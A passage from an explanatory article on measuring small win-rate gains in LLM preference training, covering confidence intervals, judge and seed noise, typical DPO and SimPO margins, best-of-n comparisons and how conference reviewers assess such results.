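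A direct comparison already pairs the two models' answers, so pairing can't reduce its standard error of 1.76 points any further. A common-reference comparison with a correlation of 0.5 has the same standard error but needs two verdicts per prompt instead of one. A very strong or very weak reference adds to this disadvantage by bringing the two models' scores closer together. When both models score about 10%, detecting the same improvement at the same correlation takes 2.8 times as many prompts as when they score about 50%, even though each score's standard error falls to 1.1 points.

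Readers can seldom do the paired analysis because papers tend to publish scores without the verdict on each prompt. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, the DPO model scores 16.77%, which is 3.6 points higher than the 13.17% for SimPO, a related method. If the scores are treated as independent, they differ by 2.0 standard errors, which is borderline. Pairing would probably make the difference clearer. Miller recommends publishing the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation.

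### Normal approximation, sign test or bootstrap

The margins so far rely on the normal approximation, which treats the average of many results as following a bell curve. The sign test avoids this assumption. It drops ties, counts wins and losses, and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. With 60 wins and 40 losses, the normal approximation gives an interval of 50.4% to 69.6%, which excludes 50%. The sign test gives a probability of 5.7%, just above the 5% cutoff for significance. A split of 61 to 39 would pass both tests. The two methods rarely disagree on several hundred prompts, but the sign test can't use a judge's probabilities or grades.

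The bootstrap instead simulates repeating the experiment. To apply it to AlpacaEval, a developer draws 805 prompts at random from the original 805, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. The developer does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. A paired bootstrap keeps both methods' results on each drawn prompt together. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula gives the same answer with less work. It is more useful for scores from a fitted model, such as length-controlled win rates and Elo ratings, provided that the developer refits the model for each draw.

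Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to Miller's advice for small tests. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. A model that wins all 20 of its comparisons gets a standard error of zero, so its interval has no width.

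They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that remains reliable on small samples. If *ŵ* is the measured win rate and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat w + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat w(1-\hat w)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 20 wins out of 20, this gives a range of 84% to 100%. The Bayesian method treats every true win rate as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. It can also give the probability that a model is better than the reference, which is about 84% after 55 wins and 45 losses. Both methods assume that every comparison is a win or a loss, so a developer has to drop ties first or use a Bayesian version that counts ties as a third outcome.

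Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, do no worse on large tests, and spare developers from guessing how large is large enough. But their simulation spread the true scores evenly from 0 to 1, including the ends, where the normal approximation is worst. For two equal models and 100 win-or-loss verdicts, the normal 95% interval contains 50% about 94.3% of the time, by a binomial calculation. For 55 wins out of 100, the Wilson interval is 45.2% to 64.4% and the normal one is 45.2% to 64.8%. The choice of interval therefore matters little for a direct comparison near 50%, but it matters for a small group, such as 20 coding prompts, or an extreme score, such as 3% against a strong reference.

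### Prompts, answers, judging and training as sources of noise

The standard error reflects several kinds of chance at once, because the choice of prompts, the sampling of answers and any randomness in the judge all affect the results. Wang separates the variance into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[s \mid x]\big)}_{\text{within a prompt}}$$

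Here *s* is the result on prompt *x*. Only adding prompts can reduce the first part, while sampling and judging several answers per prompt reduces the second.

Miller's calculations for a test with evenly spread difficulty also apply to a win rate. If a model's chance of winning is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, the total variance of 1/4 divides into 1/12 between prompts and 1/6 within them. On 805 prompts, the standard error falls from 1.76 points with one pair of answers per prompt to 1.44 with two and 1.25 with four. Sampling more answers per prompt can't reduce it below 1.02 points.

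Two versions of one model probably each have close to an even chance of winning on most prompts, so repeated sampling would help more than in this example. In Wang's measurements, within-prompt noise was usually the larger part of the total. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a paired analysis could typically detect a difference of 8 points with one answer per problem and 2 to 4 points after averaging many. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on a benchmark of software bugs, the standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling answers. All these tests mark answers right or wrong, so the figures are only a guide to win rates.

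Greedy decoding doesn't have the same benefit. If the judge is consistent, greedy decoding makes each prompt a certain win or a certain loss. The total variance in the example is still 1/4, but all of it is between prompts, so averaging over repeated answers to the same prompt can't reduce it. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

#### Repeated judging

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how much of the noise comes from the judge on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini three times, at temperature 0 and with the same instructions. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. On average, the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved away from it, so most of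 the changes cancelled out. Outcomes changed most often when the two answers were close in quality. On prompts that the judge had called exactly even in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% on prompts with the clearest winners.

The three scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, much smaller than the standard error for 500 prompts, which can reach 2.2 points. An error bar based only on rerunning the judge would therefore be far too narrow. Even so, this small variation changed GPT-4.1 mini's rank among 28 models on the benchmark's own scoring, from 11th to 7th and back to 11th, because several models had nearly equal scores.

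*Pinned and Still Unstable* repeated AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard ten times with ten models. Two runs of the same model disagreed on 0.24% of AlpacaEval verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two runs disagree on a share *f* of flat verdicts, judging adds a variance of *f*/2 to each prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is about 0.027, roughly a tenth of the total variance per prompt. That variance alone would move a score on 805 prompts by about 0.6 points.

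The study also tested whether neighbouring models on each leaderboard could be told apart. On Arena-Hard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs could not. Removing the judge's randomness from the calculation left that number unchanged, so more prompts would help more than more runs of the judge. Repeating verdicts is more worthwhile when the judge is less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found an average flip rate of 13.6% across its 29 questions, and *SGDPO* (2025) found more variation in repeated AlpacaEval judgments than in repeated MT-Bench scores.

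The standard error doesn't account for the effect of changing the judge's instructions. When Yorke asked for only the verdict, with no reasoning, and dropped several of the original instructions, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 5.7. Using more prompts would give a more precise estimate of this shift but would not remove it.

#### Training seeds

A training seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Evaluating one trained model can show whether that model improved, but a claim about the training method also depends on how much its results vary between seeds. The standard error of a single model's win rate does not measure that variation.

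*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model three times with its own method, GAPO, and three times with SimPO. Raw AlpacaEval win rates averaged 38.19% for GAPO and 33.83% for SimPO, with standard deviations of 0.48 and 1.40 points. The 4.36-point difference is about five times its standard error across seeds, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. However, three runs per method are too few to estimate the standard deviations precisely. If win rates are normally distributed across runs, the 95% confidence interval for SimPO's standard deviation is about 0.7 to 8.8 points.

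The 1.40 points may come mainly from sampling the answers rather than from the seeds. Each trained model generates new answers, and random sampling on 805 prompts can by itself move a score near 34% by more than a point. Separating the effect of sampling from that of the seeds requires several sets of answers from each trained model. The three runs also use the same prompts, so their spread doesn't include the noise from choosing those prompts. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports smaller standard deviations on its benchmarks, 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, and gains of 3.9 to 4.6 points over ordinary DPO. Comparing the gains with these deviations shows that the gains are stable across seeds, but not that they would hold on other questions.

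Wang warns against using the variation between seeds as the general standard for significance. On one test, pairs of seeds differed significantly more often than chance would explain, but on another they did so less often. A developer can check for this variation by comparing two seeds of the same method directly. If one beats the other by 3 points on thousands of prompts, a 3-point gain from a single run of a new method is weak evidence for the method.

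### Picking the best run on the test prompts

A developer who reports the version with the best test score needs a stricter significance test, because choosing the best score inflates the reported result. The table gives the average value of the highest score when every version is as good as the starting model and the errors are independent.

| Versions compared | 300 prompts | 805 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
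|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| 5 | 53.4% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 54.4% | 52.7% | 51.7% |
| 20 | 55.4% | 53.3% | 52.1% |

If ten versions are no better than the reference and their errors are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one shows a "significant" improvement, and the best of the ten has an average win rate of 52.7% on 805 prompts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the versions share prompts and a starting model, that average falls to 51.9%.

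Trying several settings is often worthwhile, because the real differences between them can be much larger than the noise. *LSC-DPO* (2026) varied DPO's setting β, which controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 19.2% with β = 0.01, 8.7% with β = 0.10 and 6.6% with β = 0.80. The paper's own method reached 22.7% at its best setting. That is 3.5 points above DPO at its best setting, but 14 points above DPO at β = 0.10. A fair comparison needs equal tuning of both methods, on prompts separate from those used in the evaluation.

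If only 805 prompts are available, a developer can choose the version on half of them and test it on the rest. The standard error of the final score rises to about 2.5 points, but a version equal to the reference again scores 50% on average. The developer can also divide the 5% significance level by the number of versions. With ten versions, the winner then needs a score of about 55% on 805 prompts instead of 53.5%. This limits false alarms but leaves the reported gain inflated. It works only if the developer counts every version tried, as well as any judges, tie rules and benchmarks tried before choosing which result to report.

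## What size of gain to expect

Papers on preference training report two different gains. One is how far the trained model beats its starting model, and the other is how far a new training method beats an existing method applied to the same starting model. The gain over the starting model is usually much larger, so a 53% win rate would be disappointing for a model compared with its starting model after a full round of preference training, but respectable for a new method compared with well-tuned DPO.

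### How far training moves a model from its starting point

The early gains were large. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to compare model-written summaries with human-written ones. A model trained on human feedback won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. Human labellers preferred OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model (2022) to GPT-3, its starting model, about 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so part of the gain came from learning to answer instructions at all. The paper that introduced DPO (2023) again used human-written summaries as the reference, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, won about 57%.

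More recent papers mostly report scores against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, so the gain is the difference between two scores. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give all the scores needed to separate the two gains. They used two versions each of the open models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, one they fine-tuned themselves and the developer's instruction-following version. They trained all four with DPO and, separately, with their own method, SimPO. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to its probability under the starting model. SimPO leaves the starting model out of the formula and uses the average log-probability per token, so long answers get no automatic advantage.

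The first three columns of figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The last two are calculated with the Bradley–Terry conversion, which is only a rough guide for length-controlled scores.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | Implied win rate, DPO over start | Implied win rate, SimPO over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 66% | 61% |
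| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 64% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 77% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 66% | 54% |

DPO added between 6.7 and 14.3 points to the starting model's score, and SimPO added another 3.8 to 6.4.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest gains in this literature. Its method raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7%, with GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge. The method combines several earlier changes to DPO, including SimPO's averaging over tokens. But ordinary DPO, carefully tuned on the same data, reached 43.7%, so about 21 of the 29 points came from tuned DPO and 8 from the new method.

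Direct comparisons with the starting model can give much smaller figures. In *RMO* (2026), Ru, Huang and Zhang trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 8,000 preference pairs from a public conversation dataset. GPT-4o then judged each trained model against its original on AlpacaEval's prompts. With ordinary DPO, the raw win rates were 53.4% and 52.8% for the two Llama models and 57.1% and 56.2% for the two Pythia models. The standard errors are about 1.75 points, so neither Llama result differs significantly from 50%. A win rate of 53% over the starting model is therefore normal for DPO on a small model with little data.

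### How far a new method beats an existing one

Ru and colleagues propose RMO, which removes doubtful preference pairs and arranges the rest so that every training batch contains both clear and unclear preferences. It also adds a term that widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace SimPO's fixed target for that gap with one that a second model estimates for each pair, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. They test versions with and without averaging over tokens. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes MixDPO, which applies DPO to pairs with a clear winner and ordinary fine-tuning to the close ones.

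| Comparison | Margin the paper highlights | Length-controlled margin over DPO | Implied direct win rate over DPO | Error bars with the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO over DPO (Meng and colleagues) | 6.4 points, a maximum | 3.8 to 6.4 in four settings | 54–61% | No |
| RainbowPO over tuned DPO (Zhao and colleagues) | None; it highlights the gain over the starting model | 8.0 in one setting | 58% | Yes |
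| RMO over DPO (Ru and colleagues) | 3.4 points, an average | 5.3 to 5.8 for four models | 56% | Yes |
| IRPO over DPO (Jang and colleagues) | 15.4 points, a maximum, in raw win rate | −2.2 to 2.7 in four settings | 45–53% | No; in an appendix, for raw win rates |
| IRPO averaged over tokens, over DPO (Jang and colleagues) | None | 2.3 to 5.7 in four settings | 52–56% | No; in an appendix, for raw win rates |
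| MixDPO over DPO (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*) | About 6 points over the best rival | 1.1 to 9.9 in five settings | 59–77% | No |

The highlighted margins are a poor guide to typical ones. IRPO's 15.4-point margin matches the difference in raw win rate on Mistral 7B Instruct, where IRPO scored 38.1% and DPO 22.7%. IRPO's answers there were about twice as long, and the length-controlled margin was 2.7 points. SimPO had higher length-controlled scores than either version of IRPO in three of the four settings. For RMO, the text gives average improvements of 3.4 points (length-controlled) and 5.2 points (raw), while the results table gives averages of 5.6 and 4.9 over ordinary DPO.

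Even an accurately reported maximum gain depends on the competing method and the benchmark. SimPO's 6.4 points are its lead over DPO in the most favourable of the four settings, and its average lead over DPO is 5.0. Its lead over the best competing method in each setting was 3.6 to 4.8 points. On Arena-Hard, SimPO beat DPO by 7.5 points for the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B but by only 1.2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

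MixDPO has the widest range because DPO, the method it was compared with, sometimes did badly. The 77% comes from training on a small dataset of about 7,000 pairs, where DPO lowered the starting model's length-controlled score from 3.7% to 2.9%. In the main comparison on Llama 3 8B, MixDPO led DPO by 19.9 points in raw win rate and 5.1 points with length control, but scored lower on Arena-Hard.

A change of judge can remove a margin of this size. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* generated new answers from the models released by Meng and colleagues and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. DPO led SimPO by 9.4% to 6.8% for the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and by 5.1% to 4.3% for the fine-tuned Mistral 7B. In the original evaluation, SimPO had led by 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. SimPO kept its lead on Llama 3 8B Instruct, 24.7% to 19.5%, but both scores were roughly half of what they had been with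 GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The new sampling of answers may explain some of the change, but probably not a drop of that size.

Adding a single component to DPO usually has a smaller effect than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues started from a DPO model at 41.9% and added six components one at a time, most of them taken from earlier methods. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, two raised the length-controlled score, by 2.4 and 1.0 points, and four lowered it, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Their full method led tuned SimPO by 3.3 points after three passes through the training data. After one pass, it led by only 0.1 points, and SimPO scored slightly higher when Llama 3 70B was the judge.

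### Best-of-n as a yardstick

It is hard to tell from a win rate alone how much better a model has become. Best-of-*n* is a useful comparison that needs no training. A developer draws *n* answers from the starting model and keeps the one a scorer rates highest.

Suppose the judge compares that answer with one more answer drawn from the same model. If the scorer and the judge rank answers in the same order and there are no ties, each of the *n* + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The best-of-*n* side holds *n* of them, so

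$$W_n = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This gives 67% for *n* = 2 and 80% for *n* = 4.

We can also calculate how far best-of-*n* moves from the starting model. The usual measure is the KL divergence. To compute it, we divide the new model's probability of writing an answer by the starting model's, take the natural logarithm, and average over the new model's answers. RLHF normally uses the same quantity to penalize drift from the fine-tuned model.

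Rank all the starting model's possible answers to a prompt, and let *u* be the share of them that are worse than a given answer. For a single answer from the starting model, *u* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* answers lies below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*<sup>n</sup>. Its probability density is therefore *nu*<sup>n−1</sup>, and

$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

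No method can reach the same win rates with much less divergence. A model's win rate over the starting model is the average *u* of its answers. The model that reaches a given average with the least divergence multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>cu</sup>, for some constant *c*. The last column gives the result.

| Answers drawn | Win rate over a single answer | KL divergence of best-of-*n* | Smallest KL divergence for that win rate |
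|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.83 |

In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO's implied win rates over the starting models are 64% to 77%, roughly what always picking the best of two or three answers from the starting model would achieve. SimPO's implied win rates over DPO are 54% to 61%, less than always picking the better of two answers from the DPO model would achieve.

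A developer would get a 55% win rate by using best-of-two on 30% of prompts and a single answer on the rest (0.3 × 66.7 + 0.7 × 50 = 55), and a 52% win rate by using best-of-two on 12%. Such modest gains need little divergence from the starting model. For a small gain *g* over 50%, written as a fraction, the smallest possible divergence is about 6*g*², which is 0.0024 for a 52% win rate and 0.015 for 55%. Doubling a small gain therefore takes about four times as much divergence. Best-of-two on 30% of prompts has an average divergence of 0.058, about four times the minimum for 55%, because it concentrates the change on some prompts instead of spreading it evenly across all of them.

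Real gains fall short of the formula when its assumptions fail:

- **The scorer and the judge disagree.** If they agree on a share *a* of pairs, regardless of how close the pairs are, best-of-two wins (1 + *a*)/3 of the time. With 75% agreement, that is 58.3%, half the ideal gain.
- **Answers tie.** If a model writes a good answer half the time and an equally bad one the other half, best-of-two finds a good answer 75% of the time. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate over a single answer is 62.5%.
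- **The answers hardly vary.** With greedy decoding, every draw is the same and best-of-*n* gains nothing.
- **The judge's preferences are circular.** There is then no single ranking from worst to best, and the derivation doesn't apply.

A trained model's KL divergence from its starting point can also be much larger than these values. Any change in wording adds to the divergence, even if it doesn't affect the judge's verdict. A large divergence with a 52% win rate therefore suggests that most of what training changed did not affect the verdicts.

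### What makes a gain small or large

#### The limit on drift

A strict penalty on divergence limits how large the gain can be. Suppose a developer uses *u* as the reward and subtracts β times the KL divergence. The best possible model then has *c* = 1/β in the factor *e*<sup>cu</sup>. Its win rate over the starting model is 50.8% when β = 10, 58.2% when β = 1 and 90.0% when β = 0.1. Rewards in practice have other scales, so these values of β don't carry over to other set-ups, but a larger β still lowers the maximum gain.

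Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the matching result for DPO and RLHF with perfect data and perfect optimisation. If a share α of people prefer answer *y*<sub>w</sub> to answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, the ideal trained model π* and the starting model π<sub>ref</sub> satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

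Suppose three quarters of people prefer the first answer, but the starting model is 100 times more likely to write the second. With β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by 3, so the ideal model is still about 33 times more likely to write the second answer. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio by 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, so the first answer becomes about 590 times more likely than the second.

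Letting a model drift further from its starting point doesn't always improve its win rate. Meng and colleagues found that a lower β increased drift but also improved win rates for the fine-tuned Mistral 7B, and they suggest that keeping a model close to a weak starting point is unhelpful. In some other settings, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, a high β worked better.

Actual training also falls well short of the ideal. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred answer in a stored pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Four public preference-trained models did so for 53% or 54% of pairs after adjusting for length, while ideal training at typical values of β would have reached 73% to 98%. When they tracked three other models during DPO training, they found that it seldom corrected a wrong ranking before overfitting began. It mostly widened the gap on pairs that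 the starting model already ranked correctly.

This may be one reason why gains are small, but ranking accuracy and win rate are only loosely related. Chen and colleagues found that the two rose together while the model was close to its starting point, then moved in opposite directions once it had drifted too far. Similarly, when Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target gap between preferred and rejected answers, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, while the win rate rose and then fell. Ru and colleagues saw the same result with their own term that widens the gap.

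#### The training data

Better preference data can matter more than a better algorithm. Jang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on two datasets built from the same collection of prompts. The model scored 39.0% after training on the first and 46.6% after training on the second, in which a stronger reward model had ranked the answers. That 7.6-point gain exceeds most of the margins between methods. SimPO gained 7.2 points from the same change.

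The gain also depends on the source of the prompts and answers. Ru and colleagues used SimPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which won 60.6% of comparisons with the original after training on the conversation dataset and 64.7% after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written ratings.

Many pairs also contain little information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that the two answers' ratings differ by less than one point in roughly half of UltraFeedback's approximately 61,000 pairs. Training on 5,000 pairs with large differences gave better results than training on 5,000 with small ones. The order of the data can also affect results as much as a new method does. Ru and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same pairs batched in different ways, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 49.7% to 56.4%.

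#### An already aligned starting model

There is less room to improve a model that already does what the judge rewards. In Ru and colleagues' experiments, DPO did better on the two Pythia models, which had no earlier preference training, than on the two instruction-following Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama had a length-controlled win rate of 50.0%.

But earlier alignment doesn't always keep the gain small. Meng and colleagues used SimPO and the stronger reward model to raise Gemma 2 9B, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, from 51.1% to 72.4%. That converts to a direct win rate of about 72% over the starting model. The model also rose from 36th to 25th place in volunteers' votes on Chatbot Arena. Its training answers came from the model itself, so the data addressed its own weaknesses, whereas Ru and colleagues' Llama models learned from a fixed set of other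 models' answers. A developer can reasonably expect a small gain from more of the kind of data an aligned model has already seen, and a larger one from data that corrects its current mistakes.

#### Prompts with little room to improve

If both models answer a prompt equally well, the verdict is a tie or a coin flip, and either pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose half of a test set is simple factual questions that both models get right, and the trained model wins 60% of comparisons on the other half. Its overall win rate is 55%. If four fifths of the prompts are easy, the same improvement gives only 52%. Harder or more open-ended prompts would make the gain more visible, but the win rate would not reflect typical use if most users ask easy questions.

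### Ranges by type of comparison

No single win rate separates a good result from a poor one. The ranges below summarise the published results, converted where necessary to a direct comparison. Apart from InstructGPT's, these results come from open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and were mostly judged by language models. The ranges may not hold for much larger models.

| Comparison | Usual direct win rate | Main evidence |
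|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following model over a model trained only to predict text | 70% or more, with some results near 50% | InstructGPT; Haldar and colleagues |
| Preference training on tens of thousands of pairs, over the starting model | 64–77% | DPO in Meng and colleagues' four settings |
| DPO on a few thousand pairs with a small model, over the starting model | 50–57% | Ru and colleagues |
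| New method over tuned DPO | 50–60% | SimPO, RainbowPO, RMO and IRPO |
| One component added to DPO | 48–52% | Zhao and colleagues' six components |

A win rate far above the expected range needs explaining, because it may reflect a real advance, longer answers, or a comparison model whose training failed. A 52% win rate is weak for preference training on 60,000 pairs but ordinary for a single change to a method that already works.

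### When a small gain is worth having

Small gains can add up. Zhao and colleagues built their method in four steps. Each step raised the length-controlled score by 1.1 to 3.2 points, and together they raised it from 41.9% to 51.7%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if four successive revisions each beat the previous version 52% of the time, the last would beat the original 58% of the time.

A gain from training also requires no extra computation each time someone uses the model. To get a 55% win rate from best-of-two, a developer would have to generate 30% more answers indefinitely and have a scorer that agreed perfectly with users. For a product with many users, a single training run may be much cheaper.

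A new method can be worth adopting even if it only ties with the old one. In Meng and colleagues' tests, SimPO needed about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard version of DPO. A single run of IRPO takes longer than one of SimPO, but IRPO has fewer settings to try. Jang and colleagues estimate that a full search on their hardware takes 11 hours for IRPO and 27 for SimPO. If the length-controlled scores are close, those savings may matter more to a developer than a point or two of win rate.

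The gain also has to outweigh any damage that training does to the model's other abilities. Jang and colleagues tested their trained versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model solved 78.1% of them, compared with 51.2% after DPO, 56.6% after SimPO and 54.6% after IRPO, although all three methods had raised its AlpacaEval score by more than 15 points. A developer whose users need correct arithmetic would be better off with the starting model.

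## How reviewers read a small gain and what answers them

A reviewer who reads that a new method won 53% of comparisons has to judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claim and whether the claim matters. A small gain may satisfy only one of these. For example, a 51% win rate on 20,000 prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be too small for many people to care. A 55% win rate on 100 prompts would matter if it were real, but it may be luck.

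### What conferences ask reviewers to check

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks its reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported and whether other researchers are likely to use or build on the results. It sets no minimum size for an improvement. It also tells reviewers that better efficiency, or new insight from testing existing methods, can be as valuable as a new method.

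Authors also fill in a checklist, in which NeurIPS (2022) asked whether they had reported error bars. They may answer "no" with a reason, and NeurIPS gives the example that error bars would take too much computing. That can justify leaving out error bars across training runs, since every extra run costs money, but not the standard error across prompts, which authors can compute in seconds from verdicts they already have.

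In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) criticises the statistical items added to the checklist since 2021 as "statistics creep". The 2021 version had a single line about error bars, and the 2023 and 2024 versions were longer. He thinks the original question was reasonable, because it is useful to know whether a randomised algorithm gives stable results. But for a win rate, that question is too narrow if authors answer it only with random seeds, because the choice of prompts is often a larger source of noise.

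NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. A missing error bar is therefore a weak objection by itself, but it becomes a strong one when the paper claims an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

The review form for AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, reflects the same concern. The conference's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) call an empirical improvement "significant" if it is well supported, with appropriate statistics and baselines (the existing methods that a paper compares with its own). A gain that lacks baselines or statistical rigour is only "somewhat significant", and results similar to the baselines are "not significant". A 53% win rate over DPO could receive any of these ratings. It might be rated "significant" if it was measured on 5,000 prompts against a well-tuned DPO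 model, and "somewhat significant" if it was reported without an error bar. The form doesn't define "similar", and a reviewer who regards 53% as a tie would rate it "not significant".

Authors can repair some omissions after the reviews arrive. NeurIPS lets them reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters and include new results, but reviewers still base their recommendations on the original submission. Putting the evidence in an appendix is also risky, because NeurIPS calls it inappropriate to put experiments there if the main claims depend on them (NeurIPS template, 2026). The confidence interval therefore belongs next to the headline win rate.

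### Objections that reviewers should avoid

ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences on language processing, publishes a list of common but poor reasons for rejecting a paper. One is that the results don't beat the best published ones. A paper may offer something else, such as efficiency, and failing to set a record is a fault only if the authors claimed one. Another is that the authors could have run an extra experiment. That is true of every paper, so a reviewer who considers the experiment essential has to explain why the paper's claim depends on it.

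The same guidelines also list common faults in papers, including missing significance tests, language-model judges that nobody has checked in the setting where they are used, and poorly tuned baselines. Both lists imply that when a gain is small, a reviewer can insist on evidence that the claim needs but can only suggest other evidence.

In *LAZYREVIEW*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) studied reviews that break this rule. They took 684 reviews of 476 papers from ACL Rolling Review in 2022 and had GPT-4 pick out 1,776 passages that seemed to criticise a paper on superficial grounds. Researchers with reviewing experience then labelled 500 of these passages. The most common poor objection was a demand for extra experiments without proper justification. Because GPT-4 had already selected the passages, this doesn't show how common such demands are in reviews generally.

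Pinpointing what is wrong with a comment is also hard. Purkayastha and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 with the 2022 guidelines and 0.52 on a new set of passages, after the team expanded the guidelines and added examples. At the start, the labellers agreed well on which passages were acceptable but often disagreed about what was wrong with the rest.

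In their data, one reviewer responded to a small gain by writing that transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another, brought no significant improvement because the results with and without it overlapped. The reviewer added that this was not surprising, and the passage appears in the dataset as an example of dismissing a paper for unsurprising results. That label fits the last remark, but the overlap is a fair objection if the paper claims an improvement, and the authors would need to answer it.

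### Is the gain only noise?

To answer this objection, authors need to give a confidence interval for the gain, the number of prompts used to measure it, and the number of versions they tried before choosing one to report.

Requiring that two methods' error bars not overlap is too strict a test of whether the methods differ. Suppose two methods both score about 50% against the same reference on 805 prompts. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points, so the intervals overlap until the scores differ by 6.9 points. But a difference of 4.9 points is statistically significant if the scores are independent, and 3.5 points is enough if the methods' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. A reviewer who rejects a 5-point difference because the bars overlap is mistaken, and authors can answer the objection by reporting the confidence interval for the paired difference.

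A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that two methods are equal. To show that a new method is within 2 points of DPO, authors need a confidence interval that extends at most 2 points on each side, which takes about 2,400 prompts even if the measured win rate is exactly 50%.

### Does the judge favour something other than quality?

The usual evidence for a small gain is a length-controlled win rate, a second judge from an unrelated model family, and a sample of human verdicts. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to ask for validation when a paper relies on language-model judges alone. Its guidelines don't specify how much validation is enough, and a small gain needs an inconveniently large amount.

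A judge can create a false 3-point gain if its accuracy is 6 points higher when the new method's answer is better than when DPO's is. If the judge is right about 80% of the time, detecting that 6-point difference with 80% power would require human labels on about 700 prompts where people prefer the new method's answer and 700 where they prefer DPO's. About 2,200 human verdicts would be enough to test for a 53% win rate directly, without the judge.

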